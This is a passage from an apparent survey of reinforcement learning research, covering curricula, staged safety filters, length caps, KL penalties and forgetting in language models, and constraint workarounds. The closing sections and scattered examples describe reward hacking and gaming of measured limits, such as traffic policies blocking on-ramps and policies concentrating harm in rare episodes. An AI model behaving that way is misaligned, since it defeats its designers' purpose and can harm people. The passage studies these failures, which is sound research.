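Except for Spot, robots that trained only on easy terrain did better on the new terrain than robots that trained at full difficulty. The full-difficulty terrain was mostly too hard to learn from. Even with the best curriculum, Go1 solved only 19% of it, and Go2, Barkour and Spot each solved at most 5%. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the Procgen results. Training on a wide range of conditions helps only if the policy succeeds often enough to learn from them.

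The last two rows show the effect of staging, because both curricula cover everything from flat ground to full difficulty. Raising the difficulty after each success gave better results than a random mix on Go1 and Barkour, and almost identical results on the other three robots. Go1 and Barkour were also still improving when training ended after a billion steps, while the others had leveled off. So the staged curriculum may have been ahead only because it trained the robots faster, and longer training with a random mix might have closed the gap.

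### Choosing levels that the learner finds hard

A program that searches for the levels where the policy earns the least will pick impossible ones, from which it learns nothing. Researchers therefore often search for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. Regret is zero on impossible levels, because no policy could do better, and on levels the policy has mastered.

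Minimizing the largest regret can lead to a different policy from maximizing average return. Suppose the delivery robot can't tell wet roads from dry ones, and half its days are rainy. If it always takes the short route, it averages 8.35 per trip, the highest average it can get, but its regret in the rain is 1. If it always takes the long route, its regret on dry days is 1.7. It minimizes its largest regret by taking the short route on 63% of trips. It then averages 0.63 less than the best route would earn in either weather, and its average return drops to 8.22.

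Nobody knows the best possible return in most tasks, so PAIRED, a method from 2020, estimates regret by training a second agent. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, a level generator and this second agent, the antagonist, are both rewarded for the gap between the antagonist's return and that of the main policy, the protagonist:

$$\text{regret}(\theta)\approx J_\theta(\text{antagonist})-J_\theta(\text{protagonist})$$

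where θ is the level. The protagonist learns to shrink the gap. This setup gives the generator a reason to collude with the antagonist by building levels that suit it, instead of levels that test both agents fairly.

Several successors drop the learned generator. Prioritized level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the policy on them again. ACCEL starts with easy levels and also makes small edits to the stored ones, so their complexity can grow. SFL scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate on that level. The score peaks at 0.25 when the policy solves a level half the time, and falls to 0.09 when it solves the level 90% of the time.

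*TRACED* (2025) adds a term for how poorly the learner predicts what happens next, and favors levels where training also improves performance on other levels. In mazes and a two-dimensional walking task, it solved more unseen levels than ACCEL and other methods, with half as many training updates.

Results on the four-legged robots were less consistent. Compared with the curriculum that gets harder after each success, ACCEL did better on unfamiliar terrain with Go2 (33.4% vs. 27.7%) and Spot (17.1% vs. 11.9%), but worse with Barkour (38.3% vs. 42.8%). PAIRED did worse than ACCEL on every robot, although it simulated twice as many steps. On W01-TEK and Go2, it also did worse than ordinary training at full difficulty.

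Gilewicz and colleagues also found that success on ordinary random terrain didn't predict success on the new kinds. On Barkour, SFL crossed only 31% of easy random terrain, about half as much as the best method, but scored highest on the new terrain, at 45%. On Go1 and Go2, too, the best method on random terrain was not the best on new terrain. An engineer who tests only in the training conditions could therefore pick a curriculum that does worse than others on new terrain.

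### Constraints introduced in stages

A designer can also phase in the constraint itself. A safety filter that learns from experience is unreliable at first, and if it blocks safe actions, the agent can't collect the data that would correct it. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) therefore switched on its filter gradually. In a grid world with forbidden squares, the filter was off for the first 10 episodes, ran in every third episode and then every second one, and stayed on after episode 30.

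Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained this way consistently earned more reward than agents with the filter on from the start, but they had less protection early on. The comparison covers only reward during training on one fixed grid, so it is evidence of faster learning but not of better generalization.

The same study tested an always-on filter that used the true simulator. On randomly generated grids, it prevented every violation, but its agent earned 1,938 per episode, compared with 8,084 for the agent with the gradual filter and 6,825 for one without a filter. The agent with the gradual filter committed 4.5 violations per episode, and the unfiltered agent committed 34. The two filters differ in more than their timing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of introducing a filter gradually. But the researchers noticed that an agent that never enters a forbidden square has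 trouble predicting what one looks like.

In 2020, Turchetta and colleagues proposed a safety curriculum that lets the learner get closer to danger. A teacher program monitors the learner and resets it before it can do damage. The teacher has several reset rules and learns which to use as the learner improves. The choice of rules affected how quickly the learner progressed.

A cost limit can start loose and tighten over time. This might help in the door example, where a limit of zero keeps CPO from training the agent to go through the door more often. With a looser limit, the agent could first learn that going through leads to reward. But the agent would cause some harm in the meantime, and when the limit tightened, CPO might still train it to avoid the door rather than to choose the harmless action behind it.

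Tightening the robot grippers' movement limit produced a policy that worked on real hardware, but this doesn't show whether training at the tighter limit from the start would have worked as well.

### Easy-to-hard order for language models

Developers often train language models on math problems and others with checkable answers, and reward each correct answer. If the problems are too hard, the model rarely gets a reward and learns little, so many developers start with easy ones.

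*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared easy-to-hard order with random order on arithmetic and logic puzzles, using the same problems and the same number of updates, then tested the models on harder puzzles than any in training. Across six models and three kinds of puzzle, no order had a consistent advantage. For example, a small Llama model trained on one kind of arithmetic problem with chains of up to 5 steps. Its accuracy on chains of 11 or more steps rose from 3% before training to 27% with random order and 28% with easy-to-hard order. A larger Llama model's accuracy rose from 44% to 87% with either order.

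Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that reinforcement learning worked better overall when problems of all difficulties were mixed together than when they were staged from easy to hard. They trained a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen before reinforcement learning, and varied the number of reasoning steps and distractions in its problems. With the same total number of problems, three stages did worse than mixing, and six did worse still. The staged models improved on hard problems but got worse on others, which they attribute to forgetting and to having to adapt to each new stage.

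They also tested the model on problems outside the range used in reinforcement learning. The training still improved its performance on problems that required following events forward, but often worsened it on problems that required working backward to a missing event.

The main evidence for staging comes from Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four levels of difficulty and tested it outside that range. In Blocksworld, the model must plan how to rearrange blocks. In Countdown, it must find a calculation that reaches a target number. MATH contains competition problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

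| Order of training problems | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix throughout | 5.3 | 9.2 | 25.7 |
| One difficulty at a time | 0.7 | 12.6 | 25.6 |
| Gradual, leaving easy problems quickly | 7.3 | 7.3 | 26.5 |
| Gradual, medium pace | 0.7 | 19.2 | 27.6 |
| Gradual, leaving easy problems slowly | 0.0 | 10.2 | 26.3 |
| Cosine schedule | 0.0 | 6.4 | 28.6 |

No single gradual schedule beat the even mix on all three tasks. The paper's headline results do so by taking the best of the three schedules for each task. The paper also gives two different scores for the even mix on Blocksworld, 5.3% and 2.6%, so a 2-point lead there means little. The gain on Countdown is more convincing, since the best schedule doubled the even mix's score. On a second model, it raised the score from 2.7% to 24.3%.

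The evidence that including easy problems helps is clearer than the evidence that their order matters. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on hard Blocksworld problems, it solved none at any level of difficulty. When it trained on the even mix, it solved at least 21% of the hard ones. *MedPsy* (2026), a paper on small medical models, compared training on easy and then hard questions with training on hard questions alone. On the hardest test, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 31.3% with staged training and 26.9% with hard questions alone. There was no comparison with a model trained on the same questions in random order, so the gain could come from including the easy questions rather than from the order.

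### Raising the limit on response length

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers usually cap its length in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training runs often raise this cap in stages. An answer that runs past it normally scores zero, even if the reasoning was sound. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows that the expected score on each problem is therefore a product:

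$$P(\text{finished in time})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{finished in time})$$

When answers have a length cap, a model can raise its score just by finishing more of them. If it finishes 60% of its answers and 70% of those are correct, it scores 42%. If it finishes 90% at the same accuracy, it scores 63%. Something like this happened in the first 100 steps of Skywork's training, which started with a cap of 8,000 tokens that cut off about 40% of answers. The training score rose because more answers fit under the cap, even though the accuracy of the finished ones dropped sharply.

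A permanent cap can do harm if it is too tight. In *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026), a cap of 4,000 tokens made a model's answers shorter but also less accurate. A looser cap may lower accuracy very little. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports an average of 44.0% on five mathematics tests after training with a cap of 8,000 tokens, and 44.4% with 12,000.

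The Skywork team trained one model with a constant cap of 16,000 tokens and another with a staged cap that rose from 8,000 to 16,000 after 540 steps. Both reached about 60% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Staging saved about 100 hours of training but didn't produce a better model.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found a larger benefit. A model whose cap started at 8,000 tokens and rose to 16,000 and then 24,000 did better on the same contest than one that started at 16,000, and a model that started at 24,000 hardly improved. However, the paper compares the models by computing time, and each training step takes more of it with a long cap, so some of the advantage may come from faster steps.

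Training in stages isn't necessary for good results, at least on small models. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model in a single stage with a fixed cap of about 16,000 tokens. The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics tests, compared with 53.1% for a model trained in nine stages with twice as much computation. The two recipes differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

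Most of these tests cover only mathematics. In the AceReason-Nemotron project, training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone also raised its score on a programming test from 37.6% to 44.4%. The gain shows transfer to another subject, but every model in this comparison had a staged cap, so the comparison can't show whether staging affected the transfer.

Learned control over answer length carries over less well to other subjects. *L1* (2025) trained a model on mathematics to write answers of a requested length. The model missed the requested length by an average of 3% on mathematics, 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge. Another 500 training steps cut the error on general reasoning to 11%.

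### Habits that outlast a restriction

A policy collects its own training data, so a habit formed under a restriction can persist after the restriction ends. If a delivery robot learns in an icy winter to take the long route on 999 of every 1,000 trips, it will rarely try the short route in spring and will be slow to learn that the short route now earns more reward. This is sometimes called *early lock-in*.

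Length caps offer a simple test, because a model trained under a tight cap might keep writing short answers after the cap is raised. The Skywork model's answers instead grew longer and more accurate as soon as the cap was raised, and within about 500 steps the model had caught up with one that never had the tighter cap. In AceReason-Nemotron, answers grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps of a similar change, and accuracy on AIME rose from 55% to 62%.

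The successor project, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), did find a lasting but useful habit. Training with a cap of 8,000 tokens lowered the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 48.4% to 44.6%. After the cap rose to 16,000, the model stayed concise and improved faster than one that had skipped the tighter stage. But the tight cap may not be the only way to get this habit, since the JustRL model cut its answers from 7,000 or 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 under its constant, looser cap.

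The cosine schedule in Parashar and colleagues' experiments provides stronger evidence of harmful lock-in. It starts with mostly easy problems and shifts smoothly toward hard ones. Its formula uses each of the four difficulties equally often over the whole run, as the even mix does, so only the order differs. On hard Blocksworld problems, the model scored 26% with the even mix and zero with the cosine schedule, even though the second half of the cosine schedule was mostly harder problems. The second model scored 39% and zero. Parashar and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to easy problems, where short, simplistic answers earn rewards.

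On MATH, the same schedule improved results outside the training range for both models. They could already solve some of the harder problems before training, so they could still earn rewards after the easy problems faded out. On Blocksworld they could solve almost none of the harder ones, and a model that keeps giving answers suited to easy problems gets no reward that would teach it to change. In Craftax, the unmasked agents' early habit of not descending did seem to fade, but they had a billion frames to stumble on the rewards for descending.

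## Does keeping a language model close to its starting point preserve its abilities?

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model can already follow instructions, write code and answer questions about history, and training it on mathematics may damage any of these abilities. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty for drifting from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as still the most popular way to limit drift when models learn from human preferences. However, many developers of reasoning models have dropped it.

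A penalty could have different effects on whether the model keeps its old skills, whether it learns the new one, and how well it does on unfamiliar tasks.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a prompt x and an answer y, the penalized problem and its solution are

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

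where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Lambert derives the solution in three steps:

1. Divide the objective by β and reverse its sign. The task is now to minimize the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β.
2. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale. The quantity to minimize becomes the KL divergence between the policy and this reweighted reference, minus log Z(x), which doesn't depend on the policy.
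3. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is the reweighted reference.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the best policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). The table shows how often that policy answers correctly.

| Chance of a right answer in the reference policy | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
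| 1 in 10 | 23% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

With β at 0.1, the model can perfect a skill it already shows one time in ten, but it can hardly use one it shows one time in a million. The penalty limits rare answers in the same way whether they are good or bad, so it protects the model from learning nonsense that a faulty scoring program rewards, but it also holds the model back from learning correct proofs by a method it almost never tries.

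The delivery robot has the same problem. In winter, it learned to take the long route on 999 of every 1,000 trips. If that policy becomes the reference and β is 1, the robot's best policy under the penalty takes the short route on only about 0.5% of trips when roads are dry, even though the short route's reward is 1.7 higher.

Under the formula, the best penalized policy also keeps the reference's proportions among answers with equal rewards. If the reference gives one right answer twice as often as another, so does the best penalized policy, whatever the value of β. When β is very small, the penalty barely limits the reward the policy can earn, but it still determines the mix of right answers.

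The penalty applies only to the prompts used in training. A model trained on mathematics is not penalized for changing its answers about history, and training may change them because the same network weights produce both. Only experiments can show whether staying close to the starting model on the new task protects old skills.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that keeping a language model close to its starting point usually preserves its abilities. They compared reinforcement learning with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems, answer science questions and use software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can.

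Each method has settings that trade learning against forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They tested the language models' old skills with six standard tests, covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot's old skills by having it open and close drawers.

As reinforcement learning improved the new skill, scores on the old ones hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in old skills. Supervised fine-tuning on science questions had the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't avoid it.

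To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this second stage, they accepted any even number as the label for an even digit and any odd number for an odd one, so many different policies could be perfectly correct. The KL divergence between the original and further-trained networks, measured only on digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

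They also tested the idea by changing the distance directly. They calculated which labels would make the small network perfectly accurate while keeping it as close as possible to its starting point, then used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from where the policy ends up, and another method that reaches a closer policy can forget less.

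The divergence that best predicted forgetting is the reverse of the usual penalty. It averages over the original model's answers, whereas the penalty averages over the trained model's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues write that no other measure came close to it, but in their small task the penalty's version explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, which is nearly as much.

These results support the claim that staying close to the starting point preserves old skills. They don't show that a KL penalty is needed to stay close, since none of the reinforcement learning on language models or robots used one.

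### Learning from the model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty itself. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on one of three skills: following instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving Countdown arithmetic puzzles. They then measured the average drop in performance on competition mathematics, two safety tests and the other two skills.

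The reinforcement learning runs used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The supervised fine-tuning runs used correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows changes in percentage points for the larger models, where a negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new skill | Gain, supervised | Drop in other skills, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Drop in other skills, GRPO |
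|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the balance between gains and drops stayed much the same, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. The penalty therefore can't be the main reason GRPO preserved old skills.

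They credit *on-policy data*, meaning answers the model produces as it trains. How recent the answers are also matters. A model fine-tuned on correct answers it had produced before training began still forgot a lot. When it instead produced a new set at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned the new task about as well as it did from the larger model's answers.

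A simulated policy with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, illustrates how training on a policy's own samples can preserve old skills. Imitation spreads the second peak toward the target and draws probability away from the first. Reinforcement learning, which trains on the policy's own samples, moves the second peak and leaves the first almost unchanged. But if the policy starts with a single peak, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than imitation does. It also begins to cause forgetting when the target is far from anything the policy already does, so on-policy data is less likely to protect old skills when the new task is very unfamiliar.

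Chen and colleagues also question how well distance predicts forgetting. Across two small models, three training methods and three tasks, they found a correlation of only 0.52 between distance and forgetting. Two small Llama models that learned to follow instructions had moved similar distances, 52 and 61, but one lost 6.9 points on other skills and the second lost 26.2. However, the correlation pools tasks with very different scales. Distances reached 1,255 on Countdown while never exceeding 62 on the other two tasks, so a single straight line would fit poorly even if distance predicted forgetting well within each task. GRPO had the shortest distance and the smallest drop in all six comparisons, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues.

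### A tendency to stay close is not a constraint

A simple example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model even without a penalty. Suppose a question has three right answers, and a model gives A 6% of the time, B 3% and C 1%, and is wrong the other 90%. If it learns to copy only its own right answers, it will give A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that no other perfectly accurate policy has a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Here the divergence is 2.3, compared with 4.6 for a policy that always answers C. If a teacher's examples were all C, supervised fine-tuning would pull the model toward that more distant policy.

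They also proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to this closest policy. The proof assumes that each update fits the policy exactly, or very nearly, to its current right answers, and that the policy is of a type that neural networks generally don't match. Real training takes small steps. In a simple policy with a separate score for each answer, a small step raises A's score twice as much as B's because the model gives A twice as often, so the mix shifts toward A. Practical training can therefore depart from the tendency the theorem describes.

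Unlike the implicit tendency, an imposed penalty changes which policy is best, and it can make the model give up reward to stay close to its starting point. That is why the model in the first example stops at 23% correct with β at 1. The implicit tendency doesn't reduce the reward, because it only affects which of the fully successful policies the model reaches. But it doesn't limit the distance either, so if only a distant policy earns the full reward, training will keep pushing the model toward it.

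Developers can also protect old skills by continuing to train them. Lambert describes how OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction into reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from 2022, to repair lower scores on standard language tests. This protects old skills directly by training on the old material, while a penalty measured on new prompts can protect them only indirectly.

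### Why some reasoning models dropped the penalty

Several reasoning models from 2025, including Magistral and Skywork's, were trained without a KL penalty. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to answer-checking programs being harder to exploit than learned models of human preference. Without a penalty, a model can explore further from its starting point. DAPO, a widely used 2025 refinement of GRPO, also removed the penalty.

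Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, argued for keeping a small penalty for moving away from the starting point. They noted that opponents of the penalty say models naturally diverge from their starting point as they learn long chains of reasoning. They thought this applied mostly to models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already reason coherently, so they thought it was worth keeping close to its starting point.

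The model was trained for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with the penalty's weight, β, set to only 0.0001. In a shorter comparison without a penalty, the model's answers quickly became less varied, as measured by entropy. The small penalty slowed this loss, as did a technique from DAPO that lets unlikely words gain probability faster, and the final run used both.

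With β that small, the penalty barely limits how probable a rewarded answer can become. Even a rewarded answer with a reference probability of one in a million would get essentially all the probability at the optimum of the penalized objective. Any benefit from the penalty must come from its effect on the mix of similarly rewarded answers or on the path of training.

### Moving the reference

Liu, Diao and colleagues found that a fixed reference could eventually limit the model's improvement. When progress stalled or validation scores fell, they made the current model the new reference and reset the optimizer, clearing its running averages of past updates.

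Resetting the reference to the current policy loosens the constraint. Under the penalized solution, training with β at 0.1 can raise the probability of the right answer from one in a million to 2.2%. If that policy becomes the reference, a second round with the same β can raise it to 99.8%. Two full rounds at 0.1 have the same solution as one round at 0.05, and each further reset loosens the constraint again. Resets keep each stage near the previous one, but the model can still end up far from where it began. If an old skill has weakened by the time of a reset, the penalty then keeps the model close to the weakened version.

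In one run, programming scores dropped sharply when training continued without a reset, and a reset restored progress. *Scaling Up RL* reports final gains of about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. The puzzle gain partly reflects formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The evidence for resets is also indirect, because each one restarted the optimizer too, and the researchers changed the training data, rewards or answer lengths between some stages. They also did not repeat the whole run without a penalty.

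### How a penalized model can still collapse

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual penalty can fail even when the reference is a strong model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using DAPO. Its reward on training problems kept rising, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME eventually began to fall. They then made the best version the reference and continued training from it with several penalty weights.

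Without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1 prevented it but also stopped the model from improving. Using the original model as the reference was even worse and led to a rapid decline.

They attribute the failure to the direction of the penalty. Suppose the reference solves a kind of problem by two methods, each half the time, and the trained model abandons the second. The divergence is averaged only over the trained model's own solutions, which all use a method the reference also uses often, so it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, however rare the second method becomes. With β at 0.1, the penalty is at most 0.07, while the reward for a right answer is 1. If the first method is a shortcut that works slightly more often on the training problems, the extra reward can outweigh the penalty. The model then does worse on new problems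 that need the second method.

The opposite divergence averages over what the reference does, so it grows without limit as the policy's probability of using the second method approaches zero. In the experiments, raising β sharply reduced the divergence used in the penalty but reduced the opposite one much more slowly, which means the penalty was better at limiting new behavior than at preserving old behavior.

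Their alternative, ARMOR, adds one of the reference model's correct answers to each group of answers used in training, changes the training objective to account for this mixture, and periodically resets the reference model. The table compares each model's best DAPO version with the same model after further ARMOR training. All figures are percentages, and the mathematics column averages three contests.

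| Model | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Science, before | Science, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.6 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.6 | 54.3 | 49.9 | 56.3 | 65.6 | 68.9 |

The added answers were enough to prevent collapse, while the new objective raised the peak but did not prevent collapse on its own. This suggests that giving a model examples of its earlier successes can preserve its abilities better than a penalty can. The result doesn't conflict with the forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw when they trained only on old answers, because most answers in ARMOR still come from the current model.

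The method didn't protect every skill in every setting. When Huang and colleagues combined it with a different base algorithm, mathematics scores rose by 1.7 points, but science fell by 1.8 and general knowledge by 1.2. They suspect this algorithm often ignored the added answers. They also used the 2024 AIME to choose which versions to report, which may have inflated the mathematics average.

### Keeping several solutions

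*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied the loss of alternative methods in a setting simple enough for proofs. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, had to find a path between two points in a graph of 100 points with one-way connections. It earned a reward of 1 for any valid path. It was trained on about a fifth of the possible pairs of points and tested on the rest.

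Without a KL penalty, the model's choices provably become less varied on average, even after it has stopped making mistakes. Chance alone can cause this. All valid paths earn the same reward, so the updates cancel out on average, but each path the model happens to sample becomes slightly more likely to be sampled again. GRPO avoids this particular drift because it makes no update when every answer in a group is right, but variety can still shrink before that point.

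With a penalty, training settles where the probability of each next step is either zero or proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(k)\,\exp(p_k/\lambda)$$

where k is the next point, $p_k$ is the probability that choosing it leads to a valid path, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This is the earlier solution with the chance of success in place of the reward. A valid step that the starting model rarely takes keeps some probability, but it can't become very likely unless λ is small.

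In the experiments, the model trained without a penalty reached 100% training accuracy and ended up with only one path for each pair. As it lost variety, further training lowered its accuracy on new pairs. Models trained with a penalty kept many paths but had lower training accuracy, and a larger λ strengthened both effects. The penalty reduced the late decline in accuracy on new pairs but also limited how much that accuracy could improve.

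Wang and colleagues conclude that a penalty helps generalization when the starting model is capable and can hinder learning when the starting model is weak. This could explain part of the disagreement over reasoning models, since *Scaling Up RL* began with a model that could already reason. But in the *ARMOR* experiments, the usual penalties failed to prevent a decline even though the reference model was the best available.

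### Old skills, new skills and unfamiliar tasks

The studies measured different outcomes, and only some of them compared training with and without a penalty.

| Study | Penalty compared with none | Old skills | New skill | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Not in language models | Measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Measured | Measured | Not measured |
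| *Scaling Up RL* | In a shorter test of variety | Not measured | Measured | Not measured |
| Huang and colleagues | On one mathematics contest | Measured for ARMOR, not for the penalty | Measured | New problems of a familiar kind |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Not measured | Measured | New pairs in a familiar network |

Only Chen and colleagues directly tested whether a penalty protects old skills, and they found little effect in most cases. Their training was fairly short, with two passes through the data. A penalty might matter more in long runs, where a model has time to drift further, but *Scaling Up RL* and *ARMOR* didn't test how penalties affect skills outside the training subjects.

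Keeping an old skill is also different from coping with a changed task. Lambert describes a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues in which a model was trained to navigate city streets using compass directions such as north and east, then tested with left and right instead. The starting model got 80.8% of individual steps right on this new version. Reinforcement learning raised that to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. The study compared two training methods, so it doesn't show whether adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning would have made the model better or worse at following the new directions.

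## When do policies satisfy a constraint but defeat its purpose?

A constraint limits something that a program can measure, which is often narrower than what the designer cares about. A policy can then learn a *workaround*, behavior that satisfies the constraint as measured but defeats its purpose. This can happen because the limit applies to an average, because the cost or reward signal omits part of the harm, or because the policy is still rewarded for the result that the constraint was meant to prevent.

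### Harm concentrated in a few episodes

Suppose a constraint limits the average cost to 25 per episode. A policy that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode satisfies it, and so does one that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and 2,500 in the hundredth. The difference may not matter to a warehouse owner if the cost counts scratches on the floor, but it matters a great deal if the cost measures injuries.

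Oh and colleagues mention two alternatives to a limit on the average total. One caps the expected cost at each step, and the other limits the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst episodes. The table compares these with other limits, assuming an episode lasts 1,000 steps and both policies incur cost evenly throughout.

| Limit | 2,500 in 1% of episodes | 25 in every episode |
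|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Expected cost of at most 0.025 at each step | Passes | Passes |
| At most 1% of episodes above 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Average of at most 100 in the worst 1% of episodes | Fails | Passes |
| No cost in any episode | Fails | Fails |

The limit on each step keeps a policy from concentrating its harm in one predictable moment, but it still averages over episodes. The limit on the share of bad episodes doesn't measure how bad they are. Once an episode's total harm passes 25, further harm doesn't count against this limit, so training still favors causing more harm if that earns reward. The first policy violates only the limit on the worst episodes and the ban on all harm. Checking the limit on the worst episodes takes a lot of data, because 1,000 test episodes contain only about ten from the worst 1%.

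A probability limit on each step is weaker than the same limit on a whole episode, which is the kind Mestres and colleagues use. If each step is safe with a probability of 99.9% and the steps are independent, only about 37% of 1,000-step episodes are safe from start to finish.

Language models can have the same problem. Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots, uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. It maximizes helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness across all prompts and answers below a limit, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

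Under a limit on average cost, training moves toward rare disasters only if they earn more reward per unit of cost than small, frequent harms do. The delivery robot makes one trip per episode and every slip has a cost of 1, so it cannot concentrate its harm in rare disasters.

### Signals that leave something out

A cost signal can also omit a kind of harm. For example, ShieldNN's filter steered a car away from pedestrians, but the car hit the curb more often in training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that constraints can prevent misbehavior but shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

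Their own work deals with flawed rewards. In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the purpose is to shorten everyone's commute. One policy was trained on average speed instead, which seems a reasonable *proxy* because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. The policy learned to block the highway's on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

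Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward over the situations that some *base policy* encounters, such as those of typical human driving. They speak of *reward hacking* when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation says nothing about what happens if they do. This suggests a constraint that keeps the new policy close to what the base policy does. They measure closeness by how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, its *occupancy measure* μ:

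$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right],\qquad \Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each Δ is the improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward. The bound holds because the proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated error that averages zero under the base policy. A new policy can raise that average only by changing the situations it visits, and χ² limits the increase. With r at 0.8, a policy that improves the proxy by 1 at a χ² of 1 must improve the true reward by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The theorem also requires that the new policy do only things the base policy sometimes does.

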